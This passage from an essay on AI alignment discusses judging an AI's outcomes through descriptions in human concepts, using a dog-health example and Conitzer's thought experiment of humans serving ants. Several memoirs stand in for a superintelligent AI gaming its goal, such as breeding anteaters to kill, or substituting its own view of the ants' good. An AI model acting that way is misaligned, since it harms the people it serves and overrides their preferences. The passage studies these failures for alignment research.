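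Scrutability suggests another answer to the question about the dog. The owner does not need to have heard of mirror-image molecules to judge the case. If someone tells her that the dog will be unable to digest food and will starve within weeks, she can say at once that it is not healthy. She judges this from her concept of health and the description of the consequences, not from the labelled examples. The difficulty is then choosing what to describe, because a summary of the dog's organs on the day of the operation would have led her to the wrong verdict. The system needs some knowledge of what owners care about to recognize that she would want to hear about the following weeks.

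### Humans who serve ants

The procedure depends on a judge who can understand the description. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines a case in which the judge cannot understand it. Ants have somehow made humans do what the ants want "by the ants' own concepts". He writes seven short memoirs by such humans, each of whom serves the ants under different rules. The ants represent us, and the humans represent an AI system far more intelligent than we are.

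In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they can do nothing when one strikes the colonies. In the second, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms to have more to kill. In others, the humans understand the fungus that is destroying the colonies, but they are only allowed to pass on information or take actions that the ants would recognize. For instance, they may lead an infected ant away from its colony but are not allowed to develop an antifungal, and the ants die in these memoirs too.

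The translation procedure would do better than several of these rules, because the judge evaluates outcomes rather than methods. Ants have no concept of an antifungal, but if they can distinguish a colony full of living ants from one full of dead ants, they would favour the outcome with the antifungal. They have no concept of an anteater farm, but the humans could describe its result as more anteaters near the nest and more dead ants. So the vocabulary can be very small, as long as it covers what matters in the outcome.

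It is no longer enough in the last memoir, where humans can send ants through space at close to the speed of light, so that the travellers age slowly and see other colonies develop at great speed. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what the ants would want if they could understand such things, and decides, after some controversy, that they would probably want to travel this way. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaning, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. He adds that if the Council maximized the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

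The procedure returns "undecided" when it applies the ants' concepts to space travel, and the result depends on the score *g*. The ants cannot choose this score because they don't know what they would be scoring. The humans could set it to zero and leave the ants at home. This would resemble the sixth memoir, in which humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants whose hills must never change. Conitzer suspects that the ants might, at some level, have liked to spread to other planets.

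We don't know how closely our position would resemble that of the ants. People can learn new concepts from one another, and Conitzer considers whether, with enough time and help, they could understand whatever an AI system discovered. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But physicists can describe what a quantum experiment will do to a crystal or a patient in words that anyone understands, and a judge may need only such descriptions for goals about crystals and patients. Our position is closer to that of the ants for goals such as a good life, where a system might offer possibilities that our present vocabulary could not convey.
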